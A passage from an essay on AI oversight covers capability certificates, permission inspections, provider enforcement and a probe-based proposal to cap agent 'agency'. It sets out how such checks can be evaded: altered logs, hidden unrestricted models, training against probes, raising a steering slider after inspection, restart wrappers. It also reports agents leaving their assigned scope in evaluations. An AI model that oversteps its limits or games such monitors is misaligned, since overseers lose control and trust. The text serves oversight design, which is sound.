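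It is also hard to interpret a finding that a model lacks an ability, because fine-tuning can restore filtered knowledge with little effort. A useful certificate would therefore state how much effort the testers put into restoring the ability, including the data and computation they used. A regulator could then judge whether a likely attacker would have similar resources.

The training data can provide better evidence than tests of the finished model. If a generator was trained only on molecules, an inspector doesn't need to try thousands of prompts to find out whether it can write phishing emails. But the developer has to prove that it disclosed all the data. In one proposed method, the developer saves copies of the model at regular points in training. An inspector then picks some of the intervals between copies and repeats the training to check that the declared data turn one copy into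 the next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says this method still needs research.

Even a sound certificate covers only one model. A company could combine a program that designs molecules with another that plans their synthesis and a third that controls laboratory machines. Each might pass a test for narrow competence, but together they could make a poison. Developers can also keep an unrestricted version of a model after selling a filtered one, and an auditor can't rule this out because deletion is hard to prove.

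Outsiders can refute a claim that a model lacks an ability by demonstrating that ability once. A regulator could pay independent researchers for such demonstrations and require the developer to withdraw the claim. This would work best for models that anyone can download, since researchers could fine-tune them without asking the developer, but it would be too late to recall those models.

### Permissions at every deployer

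To check the drug service's permissions, an inspector lists its accounts, tests whether the computer can reach the internet and reads the log of tool requests. The operator could alter that log, but the contract laboratory keeps its own record of orders. An order that appears only in the laboratory's record would show that the service had access the operator failed to declare.

Inspection takes more work as the number of deployers grows, because two companies can give the same model different permissions. If a provider has 10,000 business customers and each inspection takes two days, checking every customer once would take one inspector about 90 years. Permissions can also change the day after an inspection. Regulators would have to concentrate on dangerous uses, such as agents that control laboratories or power grids, and check a random sample of the rest.

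Model providers could help verify and enforce limits. When a model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can see many of its tool requests and can suspend a customer who breaks the rules. Cloud companies already suspend accounts for other violations. But a provider earns money from its customers, so a regulator would need to audit the provider too. If a company downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, no provider is watching, so inspectors would have to visit the company.

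### A proposal to cap agency

Boddy and Joseph propose measuring an AI system's *agency* directly, so that regulators can limit it separately from the system's intelligence. They divide agency into three parts. *Preference rigidity* is how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks. *Independent operation* is how far it can proceed without asking a person. *Goal persistence* is how steadily it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles.

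Limiting how persistently a system pursues a goal differs from limiting its breadth or computation. A trading program may deal only with markets but pursue a goal through every setback, and a small model can do the same. A much broader and larger assistant might stop and ask for help at the first difficulty.

Their measurements would come from probes, which Anthropic already uses to screen requests about cybersecurity. Developers would first record a language model's internal activity while it worked through scenarios that showed more or less of each trait. They would then train one probe to estimate the trait and another to find a direction in the activity that changes it. An operator could adjust the trait with a "slider" running from −1 to 1. To move toward the chosen value, the system would change its internal activity as it worked:

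new activity = old activity + α × direction.

The number α sets the size of the change, and a value of 1 would shift the first probe's reading by one standard deviation on a standard set of tests.

The method builds on earlier research that used probes to find and change a language model's internal representations of its user, such as the user's age or education. Boddy and Joseph argue that internal readings would be harder for a deceptive model to fake than its answers. Regulators could require tests before release, set different limits for different industries, and ban systems above a fixed ceiling. Insurers could charge more for systems with higher scores.

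Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say that their approach still needs testing. Nobody has shown that the three traits appear as simple directions inside a model, or that a score of 0.5 means the same thing in different models. The proposed units depend on how much readings vary in a chosen set of tests, so changing the tests could move a system across the legal limit even if its behavior stayed the same.

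The score would also be a proxy. A developer under pressure to meet a ceiling could train the model until the probe gave a low reading, whether or not the model became less persistent. The slider is another setting in code, so an operator could raise it after an inspection. An operator could also leave it low and write a short program that restarts the model every time it gives up, which would make the whole system very persistent without raising the model's score.

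A ceiling might even remove useful restraint. A model that always refuses to contact the laboratory, whatever its current task, might score high on preference rigidity, and lowering that score could make it easier for a user to talk the model out of refusing. Boddy and Joseph recognize that the best mix of traits depends on the job, and suggest combining low rigidity and independence with high persistence for agents in critical infrastructure. But a regulator would need evidence about which mix is safest before requiring it.

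The idea addresses a real gap, since neither a compute count nor a list of skills would show how likely an agent is to leave its assigned scope in pursuit of an objective, as some agents did in the AISI evaluations. Researchers could test the metric by scoring agents from several developers, then measuring how often each one broke its limits on new tasks. They would need to repeat the test after fine-tuning the models and after adding programs that restart them. If the scores didn't predict violations under those conditions, a company could meet the ceiling without making its agents safer.
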